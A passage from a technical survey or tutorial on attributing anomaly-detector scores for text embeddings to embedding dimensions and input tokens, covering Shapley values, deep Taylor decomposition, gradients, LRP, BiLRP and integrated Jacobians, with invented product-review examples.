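$$\phi_j = (x_j - \mu_j)\sum_{k=1}^{d} \omega_{jk}\,(x_k - \mu_k).$$

The reason is short. Adding dimension $j$ to a set $S$ changes the squared distance by

$$\omega_{jj} z_j^2 + 2 z_j \sum_{k \in S} \omega_{jk} z_k .$$

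Any other dimension $k$ joins before $j$ in half of all orders, so on average $j$ and $k$ each get half of the shared amount $2\omega_{jk} z_j z_k$. Each dimension's contribution is then a single sum of 768 terms, which a program must compute anyway to get the distance.

A dimension's contribution can be negative. The point $(1, 2)$ has a squared distance of 7.37, which divides into $-4.21$ for dimension 1 and 11.58 for dimension 2. Because the two dimensions have a correlation of 0.9, a 2 in dimension 2 makes a positive value in dimension 1 likely, so the 1 there makes the point less strange than a 0 would.

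The shortcut depends on filling the missing dimensions with their means. Many users of Shapley values prefer to fill them with their expected values given the dimensions already in the set. That generally makes the computation time exponential again, and it can change the answer considerably.

### Counterparts for other detectors

A small edit to a text can change which reference text is its third-nearest neighbour. The 768 squared differences that make up the nearest-neighbour score then all change abruptly, even though their total barely changes.

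For the one-class support vector machine, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, first change the quantity they explain. The usual score cannot exceed $\rho$ however remote a text is, because every similarity falls to 0. They use

$$o(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(r_i, x)$$

instead, which ranks texts in the same order and keeps growing with distance. With the usual kernel, this equals $-\log \sum_i e^{-h_i}$, where $h_i = \gamma\lVert x - r_i\rVert^2 - \log \alpha_i$. The smallest $h_i$ dominates the sum, so $o$ behaves like a softened minimum over distances. Kauffmann and colleagues call this min-pooling: a text is an outlier only if it lies far from every reference text that carries weight.

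Deep Taylor decomposition then works backwards through the two steps. It divides $o$ among the reference texts, with most going to the nearest, and divides each reference text's part among the dimensions in proportion to the squared differences:

$$R_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, m_i\, \frac{(x_j - r_{i,j})^2}{\lVert x - r_i \rVert^2}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\alpha_i K(r_i, x)}{\sum_l \alpha_l K(r_l, x)}.$$

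Here $m_i$ is the smaller of $o$ and $\gamma\lVert x - r_i\rVert^2$. The result is a weighted combination of nearest-neighbour explanations that changes smoothly with the text.

A simpler approach would rank dimensions by the slope of the score, which is how fast the score changes when each dimension changes a little. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that the slope of a distance is the same close to the data as far away, so it doesn't measure how anomalous a text is. They add that the slopes cancel midway between two groups of normal data, so every dimension gets zero at a point that belongs to neither group. When they removed dimensions from small colour photographs in the order each method ranked them, the outlier score fell fastest with deep Taylor decomposition.

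An autoencoder's reconstruction error is also a sum, in which dimension $j$ contributes $(x_j - D(C(x))_j)^2$. But all dimensions pass through the same narrow layer, so an odd value in one dimension distorts the reconstruction of the others.

Score-matching detectors produce a direction as well as a size. Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany (2026), in *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, add noise to normal data and train a network to predict the way back to the clean point. The trained network approximates the density gradient,

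$$g(x) = \nabla_x \log p^+(x),$$

the direction in which normal data become more common fastest. Its length is the anomaly score. The size of $g_j$ ranks dimension $j$, and its sign shows whether a higher or a lower value would bring the item closer to normal data. Averaged over 57 tabular datasets, the detector had an AUPRC of 0.627, the best of the methods in the comparison, so the explanation does not come at the price of accuracy there. With embeddings of images it was competitive but did not lead.

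For Gaussian data, the density gradient is $-\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, and the Shapley contribution is just

$$\phi_j = -(x_j - \mu_j)\, g_j(x).$$

At $(1, -1)$ the gradient is $(-10, 10)$, which points toward a lower value in dimension 1 and a higher value in dimension 2. But the gradient has the same weakness that Kauffmann and colleagues found in slopes. Halfway between two equal clusters, the density gradient is zero. Because the gradient's length is also the score, the detector would miss a text there.

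### How correlation spreads the blame

Suppose the correlation between two dimensions is 0.9 and a text's embedding should be $(1, 1)$, an ordinary point, but a fault changes dimension 2 from 1 to $-1$. Each dimension's contribution to the score rises from 0.53 to 10. Dimension 1 therefore accounts for half the score, even though the fault didn't change it.

The closed form shows that if dimension $k$ moves by $\delta$, the contribution of every other dimension $j$ changes by $(x_j - \mu_j)\,\omega_{jk}\,\delta$. That contribution stays the same only if dimension $j$ is at its mean or $\omega_{jk} = 0$. Few dimensions will meet either condition in an embedding with hundreds of correlated dimensions.

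Different methods also divide the anomaly score differently among the dimensions. The table shows how each method divides it for the point $(0, 2)$, again with a correlation of 0.9. The autoencoder is the simplest possible, with a middle layer of one number, the point's position along the direction $(1, 1)$.

| Method | Share of dimension 1 | Share of dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, missing dimensions set to their means | 0% | 100% |
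| Shapley value, missing dimensions set to their expected values | 40% | 60% |
| Squared density gradient | 45% | 55% |
| Reconstruction error of the autoencoder | 50% | 50% |

If the text started near $(0, 0)$ and dimension 2 rose, the top row is right. But the text may have started near $(2, 2)$, which is also unremarkable, with a squared distance of only 4.2, and then dimension 1 fell. In that case, the top row assigns the whole score to the wrong dimension. Both changes end at $(0, 2)$, so no calculation on that point can show which one happened.

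Mayrhofer and Filzmoser give a five-dimensional example in which all correlations are 0.9 and the observation is $(0, 1, 2, 2.2, 2.5)$. Measured from the mean, the contributions are 0, $-5.07$, 9.87, 15.26 and 24.84, and a procedure that corrects the dimensions with the largest contributions one after another picks dimensions 3, 4 and 5. They then replace the mean with a local reference point, which estimates what each value should have been from the values that look normal. The contributions become 34.89, 7.07, $-0.86$, 1.28 and 4.88, and the procedure picks dimensions 1 and 2 instead.

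They also ran simulations on data with 5 to 40 dimensions, altering 10 to 40 per cent of the values in each column so that each value looked ordinary alone but the combination broke the correlations. With the mean as the reference point, 77 per cent of the flagged values had really been altered when correlations were low, 86 per cent when they were moderate, and 55 per cent when some were as strong as 0.9. The local reference point raised these figures to 88, 95 and 92 per cent, though it found somewhat fewer of the altered values. It did worse than the mean in another simulation, where the altered values had shifted upwards and correlations were low.

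Error rates from work on faulty sensors show the same problem. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) score a set of sensors by how improbable its readings are under normal conditions. They simulated two correlated sensors, with a fault only in sensor 2. In some cases, a test based on sensor 1's Shapley value flagged sensor 1 as faulty with a probability that approached one as the fault grew. A test that used only sensor 1's reading seldom did so.

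This happens because sensor 1's Shapley value contains the term $a^2\rho^2 / (4(1-\rho^2))$ when sensor 1 reads exactly its mean, both sensors have unit variance, their correlation is $\rho$ and the fault has size $a$. As $a$ grows, this term eventually passes any threshold. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's closed form works better here and localizes a gross error fairly well, because the contribution of a dimension without a fault grows only in proportion to $a$, while that of the faulty one grows with $a^2$. However, the unusual texts that a moderator most needs help with are often nearer the threshold, where the two contributions are of similar size.

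Shapley values are sometimes the better guide. Fang and Blum (2026) repeated the comparison in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, using the best possible classifier for a known type of attack. With independent sensors, the Shapley test and the single-sensor test were identical. With two strongly correlated Gaussian sensors and a constant added to one reading, the Shapley test made more errors than the single-sensor test when the correlation was negative and fewer when it was positive. An embedding's dimensions have correlations of both signs, so an operator cannot predict from these results which test will make fewer errors.

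### Estimating the covariance matrix

The examples so far assumed that the covariance matrix was known. In practice the detector's builder estimates it from the reference set, and errors in the estimate cause errors in the contributions. If the true correlation is 0.5, dimension 1 of the earlier point $(1, 2)$ contributes exactly 0. An estimate of the correlation from 50 texts will typically be off by about 0.1. Dimension 1 contributes 0.24 if the estimate is 0.4 and $-0.31$ if it is 0.6, so whether it raises or lowers the text's anomaly score depends on which 50 texts are in the reference set.

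A 768-dimensional embedding has 294,528 such correlations. With 768 reference texts or fewer, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the formula cannot be applied. With somewhat more texts, the inverse exists but is inaccurate. By a standard result for Gaussian data, the estimated inverse is on average 4.3 times its true size with 1,000 texts and about 8 per cent too large with the shop's 10,000 reviews, though individual entries can be off by much more.

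The worst errors come from directions in which normal texts hardly vary. If $u_m$ are the principal directions of the data and $\lambda_m$ the variances along them, then

$$s_{\text{M}}(x)^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{d} \frac{(u_m^{\top} z)^2}{\lambda_m}.$$

A direction with a variance of 0.001 has a weight of 1,000, but estimating the variance as 0.0005 would double that weight. Differences in variance too small to estimate reliably can therefore determine which dimensions receive the largest shares of the score.

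One remedy is to keep only the directions with the largest variances. In *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data*, Mayrhofer, Radojičić and colleagues (2026) do this for measurements that form curves over time, where the covariance generally has no inverse. They extend the closed form to such data, again in linear time, so that each contribution belongs to one variable in one stretch of time. However, two different curves can be at distance zero if they differ only in the discarded directions. An embedding that was unusual only in those directions would likewise score zero.

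Another remedy is to assume a simpler structure for the covariance, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate. Mayrhofer and colleagues found that with small to moderate samples the simpler estimate often did better even when its assumption was false. They studied curves, but embeddings involve the same trade-off between bias and noise. With either remedy, the list of top dimensions depends partly on a setting the analyst chose, so it is worth recomputing the list with other settings or with half the reference set before relying on it.

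### Columns with names

Despite these difficulties, the method works well on ordinary tables. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser applied it to 245 cars from the website of the television programme *Top Gear*, each with 11 numerical attributes. Miles per gallon contributed most to the scores of the three most unusual cars, which were all hybrids. Acceleration contributed most to the score of the Ssangyong Rodius. The published data listed its acceleration as 0, which is plainly an error, so dividing the score led directly to the cause of that anomaly.

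The local reference point also revealed a difference between two sports cars that were both flagged mainly for their price. The Pagani Huayra, at 1,350 kilograms, was also much lighter than one would expect of such an expensive car, while the Bugatti Veyron's weight of 1,990 kilograms contributed little. To trace such combinations, Mayrhofer and Filzmoser use an interaction value for each pair of columns, $2\omega_{jk} z_j z_k$. For the Pagani, the value for price and weight stood out.

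Livernoche and colleagues show the same advantage with thyroid tests. In one patient's record, the density gradient picked out two low readings, one for a hormone-binding protein and one for a measure called T3 uptake. The two normally move in opposite directions, so a doctor can see at once why it is odd for both to be low. The researchers add that the gradient reflects what the model learned to treat as normal, which may differ from what is medically normal.

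Text can have named columns too, if each dimension stands for a word. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a one-class support vector machine on neutral comments, using dimensions that each recorded whether a particular word stem occurred. In a sarcastic insult that opened with "Fantastic!", the stem "fantast" received the most relevance, ahead of "idiot", because neutral comments seldom contain "fantast". The absence of common words such as "the" and "to" also received some relevance. Any moderator can read this explanation and judge whether it matters, although it doesn't identify sarcasm or malice.

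An embedding's dimensions can't be interpreted this way. Suppose the shop switches to Mahalanobis distance and the largest contributions to the kettle review's score come from dimensions 412, 87 and 603. The moderator can't recognize an impossible value, as with the Rodius, or notice that two values contradict each other, as the doctor can. The density gradient would give a recommended change for each of the 768 numbers, but quite possibly no review has the corrected vector as its embedding.

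Even the ranking of dimensions is less reliable than it is for cars. With an identity covariance matrix, the point $(3, 0)$ has a squared distance of 9, with contributions of 9 and 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes its coordinates to $(2.12, 2.12)$ and the contributions to 4.5 each, but the score is still 9. Rotating a table of cars would be pointless, because a column that mixed price and weight would not be useful. But there is at best a weak reason to prefer an embedding's original axes, so attributing the score entirely to dimension 1 and attributing it equally to both dimensions can be equally correct for the same text.

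The contributions can still serve as an intermediate result, which other methods carry back through the pooling step and the encoder to the words.

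## Tracing the score back to the words of the input

The moderator can find out which words matter by removing some of them and scoring the review again, without looking at the embedding's dimensions. This treats the encoder and the detector as one function that takes a text and returns a number. Other methods trace the score back through the distance, the pooling step and the encoder's layers, which requires access to the encoder's weights and internal values. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, prefer methods that use a model's internal state, because the results depend directly on what the model computes.

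A shop that buys its embeddings from a commercial service can't use gradients to trace the score back to the words, because the service returns only the embedding. The shop runs the detector itself, so it can still calculate how the score responds to each dimension of the embedding. But to find out which words affect the score, it can only send altered texts to the service and compare their scores.

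### Deleting words and scoring again

Let $s(w)$ be the anomaly score of text $w$, and let $w_{\setminus S}$ be the same text without the tokens in a set $S$. The effect of those tokens is

$$c(S) = s(w) - s(w_{\setminus S}),$$

which is positive if they raised the score. Here are some invented results for the kettle review, whose threshold is 0.42.

| Deleted from the review | New score | Effect |
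|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.47 | |
| "tribunal" | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| "adjourned" | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| "tribunal" and "adjourned" | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| The whole phrase about the tribunal | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Six tokens about the handle | 0.48 | −0.01 |

Without the tribunal phrase, the review's score falls below the threshold, so its length alone would not have got it flagged. In the control, shown in the last row, removing six arbitrary tokens doesn't lower the score.

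A moderator who deleted one word at a time would probably have missed the phrase. Either "tribunal" or "adjourned" alone is enough to make the passage read like a court report, so deleting one changes little, and the effect appears only when both are deleted.

Single deletions can also miss words that are unusual only in combination. Suppose another review mentions bleach twice and vinegar twice as ways of cleaning a kettle. Many earlier reviews mention one or the other, but hardly any mention both, perhaps because mixing them releases chlorine gas. The review scores 0.45. Deleting any one of the four mentions leaves both words in the review, and the score stays at 0.44 or above. Deleting both mentions of either word lowers it to 0.36, and deleting all four lowers it to 0.35.

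If each word had occurred only once, deleting one word at a time would have found them both, but their effects would not have added up. Deleting either word alone would lower the score by 0.09, for a sum of 0.18, but deleting both lowers it by only 0.10.

Testing every pair of tokens in a 200-token review takes 19,900 scorings, and testing every subset is impossible. Deleting whole sentences first and then dividing up the sentence with the largest effect takes fewer scorings. This method would find the tribunal phrase, but it could miss the bleach and vinegar if the four mentions were in different sentences.

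Deletion also produces texts that nobody would write, such as "the adjourned until Thursday". The broken sentence may itself be unusual, which can hide the effect of removing the word. Masking replaces the word with a neutral marker, which keeps the other words in position. BERT's training texts included such markers throughout, but the reference reviews contain none, and a commercial service may process a typed-in marker as ordinary characters. With either method, a different reference review may become the third-nearest, so that the scores before and after the change are distances to different texts.

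### Surrogate models and sampled Shapley values

LIME, a method from 2016, deletes many random combinations of words and summarizes the results with a simple formula. Let $m_t$ be 1 if an altered text keeps token $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. LIME scores the altered texts and fits

$$s(m) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta_t\, m_t,$$

giving more weight to texts that stay close to the original. The coefficient $\beta_t$ is then the attribution of token $t$. This linear formula is called a local surrogate, because it stands in for the detector near one text.

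Estimating the 201 coefficients for the kettle review takes at least 201 scorings, and in practice far more, unless the analyst assumes that most coefficients are zero. *TokenShapley* (2025) says that ContextCite, a surrogate method that traces a chat model's answer to its sources, is meant mainly for whole sentences because fitting it to tokens takes too much computation. The formula also has no term for bleach and vinegar together, so it spreads their joint effect over the two separate coefficients.

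Shapley values, which the previous section applied to dimensions, can also divide the score among words. Calculating them exactly is infeasible for 200 tokens, but sampling gives an estimate. Starting from an empty text, a program adds the tokens one at a time in a random order, placing each in its original position, and records how much each one changes the score. It repeats this with other random orders and averages each token's changes. Each order takes about 200 scorings, so 50 orders take about 10,000. The changes within each order add up to the score of the full text minus that of the empty one.

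Diop (2026), in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, objects that LIME and SHAP (a family of Shapley approximations) query a detector thousands of times for each item and still only approximate it. Better sampling helps somewhat. Randl and colleagues used about ten altered inputs per item when they divided a chat model's answer among the documents it had read. Their estimates were more accurate when they drew the altered inputs in complementary pairs, where one contains exactly the documents that the other lacks, and averaged over repeated subsamples. At ten altered inputs per token, the kettle review would need 2,000 scorings. For individual tokens, Randl and colleagues switched to a gradient method, because the computation it needs does not grow with the number of tokens in the same way.

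Shapley values do find both words in the two examples above. With the rest of each review left in place, "bleach" adds 0.01 if it comes before "vinegar" and 0.09 if it comes after, so each word gets 0.05. "Tribunal" adds 0.03 before "adjourned" and 0.01 after, so those two get 0.02 each. But the equal shares look alike in both cases, although either legal word is nearly enough alone and the cleaning agents matter only together. The interaction

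$$s(\text{both}) - s(\text{first only}) - s(\text{second only}) + s(\text{neither})$$

tells them apart. It is $+0.08$ for bleach and vinegar and $-0.02$ for the legal words. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) computes interactions between tokens on top of an existing attribution method. On a recipe prompt for the language model Gemma 3, single-token attributions ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, and the interactions added the pair "honey" and "butter".

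### Gradients

If the shop has the encoder's weights, it can replace thousands of scorings with one calculation. Before a transformer mixes in any context, it looks up a fixed vector for each token, here called the input vector $e_t$. Gradient times input multiplies this vector by the slope of the score:

$$\alpha_t = e_t^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_t} s$$

*ABLE* (2026) uses this formula to measure how each token of a question affects a language model's answer, partly because it takes only one forward and one backward pass per text. In the nearest-neighbour detector, the backward pass starts from

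$$\nabla_x s = \frac{x - r_{(3)}}{\lVert x - r_{(3)} \rVert},$$

a vector of length 1 that points from the third-nearest review to the new one. The encoder's derivatives then carry it back to the tokens. A token gets a large attribution if lengthening its input vector slightly would push the embedding directly away from that neighbour.

The slope describes only how the score responds to small changes around the actual text. For example, the function $f(z) = \min(z, 1)$ has slope 0 at $z = 2$, so gradient times input gives 0 there, even though raising $z$ from 0 to 2 raises $f$ from 0 to 1. The method could miss the effect of the tribunal phrase in the same way if the encoder's response to legal vocabulary had already levelled off.

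Integrated gradients, published in 2017, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline input $a^0$ to the actual input $a$. Here $a$ lists all the numbers in the text's input vectors, and number $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = (a_i - a_i^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_i}\bigl(a^0 + \alpha(a - a^0)\bigr)\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in $f$.

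This works in general because the slopes along the path, each multiplied by $a_i - a_i^0$ and added up, give the rate at which the score changes there. Integrating that rate gives the total change, so

$$\sum_i \phi_i = s(a) - s(a^0).$$

A token's attribution is the sum of the values that belong to that token. A program approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and anyone can check the approximation by comparing the two sides of this equation.

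### What to use as the baseline

The equation shows why it is difficult to choose a baseline in anomaly detection. The usual baselines are an empty text, a row of padding tokens (the blanks that fill up short inputs) or a row of masks, and none of these looks much like a review of a kitchen appliance. If the padding scores 0.90, the attributions for the kettle review add up to $0.47 - 0.90 = -0.43$. Because the total is negative, the attributions explain why the review is closer to normal than the padding is, but the moderator wanted to know why it is farther from normal than other reviews.

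Sampled Shapley values have the same problem because they start from an empty text. A surrogate model has it to a lesser degree if many of its altered texts are missing most of their words.

Randl and colleagues compared baselines for integrated gradients on search encoders, using 200 samples from a question-answering dataset. The best baseline replaced every token except the opening and closing markers with the encoder's marker for an unknown word. This result may not carry over to anomaly scores, because a document full of unknown words may be neutral for a search query but still lie far from every normal review.

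A normal text seems a better baseline, but the attributions then depend on which tokens someone chose to replace. Suppose the moderator replaces the tribunal phrase with six tokens about the lid sticking, and the edited review scores 0.38. With this text as the baseline, the attributions add up to 0.09. Because $a_i - a_i^0$ is 0 wherever the two texts agree, the whole 0.09 goes to the six tokens that the moderator had already picked out. The method can divide the difference among those tokens, but it can't show that they were the right ones to replace.

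An unrelated normal review avoids this but has different words at almost every position, so the path runs through inputs in which, say, token 40 is half "handle" and half "toast". Averaging over many normal reviews makes the result depend less on any one of them, but requires repeating the calculation for each.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score and passes it down through the network one layer at a time. If unit $k$ in one layer holds relevance $R_k$, LRP divides it among the units $j$ in the layer below according to how much each contributed:

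$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{q_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} q_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit above them, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. The total relevance stays the same at every layer.

Kauffmann and colleagues' method for the one-class support vector machine traces the score back through the last two steps, first to the nearby reference texts and then to the embedding dimensions. Ruff and colleagues describe how many other detectors can also be written as a three-stage network of feature extraction, distance computation and pooling, even if they weren't built as networks. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives the rules for continuing the backward pass through a deep feature network. In a text detector, that network would be the encoder, and the relevance would be assigned to the tokens.

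With nearest-neighbour detectors, the explanation also changes abruptly when another text becomes the third-nearest. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) addresses a similar problem in nearest-neighbour classifiers by spreading the relevance over a band of neighbours around the decisive one. A shop could do the same with, for example, the second- to fourth-nearest reviews.

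Transformers need special rules because an attention layer multiplies weights by vectors, and both depend on the input. A simple backward pass therefore doesn't preserve the total relevance. To address this, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, treat the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, along with the divisor that rescales each vector between layers. This changes only the backward calculation, so the embedding and the score stay the same. But a word then gets no credit for changing how much attention other words receive. If "tribunal" affected the embedding mainly by drawing attention away from "limescale", these rules would understate its influence.

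Researchers now often use a variant called AttnLRP for large language models. It no longer strictly preserves the total at every layer, but *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses it because its attributions reflect what drove the output more faithfully than those of the alternatives.

### Why similarity depends on pairs of words

The squared distance between a review's embedding $x$ and a reference embedding $r$ is

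$$\lVert x - r \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2 - 2\,x^{\top} r .$$

The last term multiplies the two texts together, so the word "Thursday" in one review brings that review closer to another only if the other contains something that matches the word. Opitz and colleagues conclude that explaining similarity scores requires second-order methods, which assign importance to pairs of features, one from each text.

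An anomaly detector is a somewhat easier case, because its reference set stays fixed while the new text varies. Gradients or LRP can therefore still divide the score among the words of the new text, but they don't divide it among the words of the reference text. The moderator learns that "tribunal" raised the score but not which words of the neighbouring review it did not match.

Two second-order methods exist for text encoders, and they share a structure. First, each token $t$ of one text gets a vector $g_t$ that holds its share of every embedding dimension, and each token $u$ of the other text gets a vector $h_u$ of the same kind. The attribution for the pair is then

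$$A_{tu} = g_t^{\top} h_u .$$

These values form a table with a row for each token of the first text and a column for each token of the second. For the 200-token kettle review and a neighbour of 150 tokens, the table has 30,000 entries. The methods differ in how they calculate the shares.

**BiLRP** obtains them by running LRP separately for each of the embedding's $d$ dimensions. If $e_m$ is the part of the encoder that computes dimension $m$, and $a$ and $b$ are the two texts' inputs, then

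$$\text{BiLRP}(a, b) = \sum_{m=1}^{d} \text{LRP}(e_m, a) \otimes \text{LRP}(e_m, b),$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every relevance in the first text by every relevance in the second.

Vasileiou and Eberle tested BiLRP on a task with a known answer. They trained a BERT encoder so that the similarity of two sentences equalled the number of nouns they shared, then checked whether each method attributed the similarity to those nouns. The average cosine similarity between the attributions and the true pairs was 0.81 for BiLRP, 0.62 for a second-order version of gradient times input, and 0.67 for comparing the final token vectors. In a second test, on ordinary sentences, they started with an empty sentence and added the tokens in order of relevance. The embedding approached that of the full sentence fastest with BiLRP's ordering.

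The explanations were also odd for a standard BERT model with average pooling. Across a benchmark of sentence pairs, the two sentences' closing markers contributed more to similarity than any other pair of tokens, including pairs of words. Tuning the encoder for similarity greatly reduced this effect.

**Integrated Jacobians**, from Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, apply the idea of integrated gradients to both texts at once. A Jacobian is the table of slopes of every embedding dimension with respect to every input number, and the method averages it along the path from the baseline:

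$$(J_a)_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial e_k}{\partial a_i}\bigl(a^0 + \alpha(a - a^0)\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

With $b$ as the second input and $b^0$ as its baseline, the similarity is

$$e(a)^{\top} e(b) = \sum_{i,j} (a - a^0)_i\,\bigl(J_a^{\top} J_b\bigr)_{ij}\,(b - b^0)_j .$$

The method adds up the terms for each pair of tokens to produce the table. In one example, it matched "not … good" in one sentence about coffee with "bad" in the other.

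The formula is exact only if the baseline's embedding is zero. Möller and colleagues make it zero by subtracting the embedding of a row of padding tokens from every embedding, and they compare the results by dot product. That changes the similarity scores, so they had to retrain the encoder. The correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9 per cent for their best model and from 86.1 to 77.7 per cent for RoBERTa. A later version works on unmodified encoders but is approximate. Opitz and colleagues report that its results correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) applies this approximate version to CLIP, a model that compares texts with images.

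The error depends on how far back the attribution goes. With 50 steps, Möller and colleagues' attributions to the ninth layer of their best model missed the actual similarity by 0.005 on average. The seventh layer needed 1,000 steps for an error of 0.002, and for still earlier layers the error had not settled after 2,500. Attributions to the input vectors themselves were more accurate for RoBERTa, with an error of about 0.01. A moderator needs attributions to the words of the input, but for the best model, accurate attributions took little computation only at later layers such as the ninth, where context has already mixed the vectors.

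The tables are also hard to shorten. The top 5 per cent of token pairs added up to 77 per cent of the similarity on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because large positive and negative entries cancel. The deviation fell below 5 points only with at least 78 per cent of the pairs. A moderator who reads only the ten strongest pairs could be quite wrong about why two reviews are similar.

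### Explaining the distance to one neighbour

The token shares also lead from similarity back to the anomaly score. For integrated Jacobians, the shares $g_t$ add up to $x$ minus the baseline's embedding, and the shares $h_u$ add up to $r$ minus its own baseline's embedding. If the two baselines have the same embedding, it cancels, and

$$\lVert x - r \rVert^2 = \sum_t g_t^{\top}(x - r) \;-\; \sum_u h_u^{\top}(x - r).$$

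Each token of the new review contributes to the extent that its share points away from the neighbour. The neighbour's tokens contribute too, so a review can be unusual partly because of what it leaves out. A detector that uses plain Euclidean distance also doesn't need the retraining described above, because the baseline cancels.

In this invented example, the kettle review's third-nearest neighbour is a kettle review about limescale, and its fourth-nearest is a toaster review complaining that delivery was delayed until Thursday.

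| Part of the text | Third-nearest (kettle) | Fourth-nearest (toaster) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the handle | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Complaint about the lid | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Sentence about limescale | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Phrase about the tribunal | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| The neighbour's own words | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Squared distance | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The tribunal phrase accounts for half of the squared distance to the other kettle review. For the toaster review, which also mentions Thursday, the limescale sentence contributes twice as much to the squared distance as the phrase does. If the shop removed the other kettle review from its reference set, the score would rise only from 0.47 to 0.49, but the main explanation would change from a stray legal phrase to an ordinary remark about limescale. It is therefore worth checking several neighbours and trusting mainly the words that stand out against most of them.

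### Cost and larger encoders

BiLRP needs one backward pass per embedding dimension for each text. With 768 dimensions, a pair of texts needs 1,536 passes, which took Vasileiou and Eberle about two minutes on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. They point out that the relevances for a text can be stored and reused, so a shop could prepare its reference reviews in advance. Integrated Jacobians repeat the backward passes at every step along the path.

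The largest embeddings in Xiao and Fan's benchmark have 4,096 dimensions, so each pair would need 8,192 passes through a much bigger network. Memory use also grows. For a 200-token text, a full Jacobian has about 118 million entries if the input vectors and the embedding both have 768 dimensions, and 3.4 billion if both have 4,096.

Recent tests of token attribution have rarely used embeddings from large models. The two search encoders that Randl and colleagues explained in 2026 have 110 million and 568 million parameters, whereas the Mistral encoder in Xiao and Fan's benchmark has about 7 billion. *Xetrieval* (2026) still cites the methods from 2023 and 2024 as its examples of explaining search similarity through pairs of tokens. Work on next-word prediction has used larger models. In *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues compared gradient-based attributions on six large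 language models by removing tokens, and two of their own methods significantly outperformed established ones in 10 of 12 settings. These results suggest that token attribution can work at this scale, but they concern next-word predictions rather than distances between two averaged vectors.

### Attention weights

Some tools skip all of this and display the encoder's attention weights, which it computes anyway. *AnomalyExplainerBot* (Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot, AnomalyExplainer, that flags entries in computer logs and explains them. Its detector is a RoBERTa model trained on 4,000 log entries labelled normal or anomalous, so it classifies entries rather than measuring their distance from a reference set. It classified 99.6 per cent of 500 test entries correctly. Another model, Falcon-7B, found none of the anomalies and still classified 95.4 per cent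 of the entries correctly, so only about 23 were anomalous. RoBERTa found 91 per cent of the anomalies.

To explain a flag, AnomalyExplainer averages the attention each token receives across all layers and attention heads and lists the tokens with the highest averages. It also lists the most narrowly focused heads and warns if markers such as the opening token receive a lot of attention. A separate tab plots the attention weights and attributions from Captum, a software library that includes gradient and deletion methods.

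Attention weights are weak evidence of how much each word influenced the score. In each layer, a token contributes its attention weight multiplied by a transformed version of its vector, so a token with less attention can have more effect. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on one of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5. Attention to one word's position may also pick up information from other words, because earlier layers mix information between token vectors.

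Attention weights also don't depend on the detector. If two shops used the same encoder with different reference sets, the kettle review would have identical attention weights in both, even if only one shop flagged it. Möller and colleagues, citing earlier work, conclude that attention weights alone cannot explain a prediction.

Balasubramanian and colleagues did not report testing whether the highlighted tokens caused the classifications. They did ask 13 people, one of them a security analyst, to try the system. Most found the chatbot's written explanations helpful. Four rated the visualizations very useful, but seven either did not use them or did not find them useful. Several complaints were about timeouts and stray HTML code, so it is hard to tell whether the attention plots would have helped more if they had loaded properly.

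## Scoring every token instead of the whole text

The methods in the previous section start from a single score for the whole text and then work out which words produced it. A detector can instead score each token and compute the text's score from the token scores. If the text's score is the average of the token scores, each token's share is its own score divided by the number of tokens, so no attribution method is needed.

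These shares explain only the detector that computed them. If the shop keeps flagging reviews by their whole-text embeddings and adds a token scorer only to highlight words, the highlighted words may have little to do with the flag. The shop also needs a vector for every token, and commercial services that return only one embedding per text don't supply these.

### A memory bank of normal words

Cao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Token-Level Text Anomaly Detection*, introduced TokenCore, which applies the nearest-neighbour rule to words. It runs BERT on a set of normal texts. BERT splits many words into several tokens, so TokenCore merges their vectors by taking the largest value in each dimension. For example, $(0.2, 0.9)$ and $(0.6, -0.1)$ become $(0.6, 0.9)$. The resulting word vectors form a memory bank $\mathcal{M}$. For a new text of $T$ words with vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$,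 the word scores and the text's score are

$$s_t = \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert h_t - m \rVert, \qquad s(\text{text}) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t .$$

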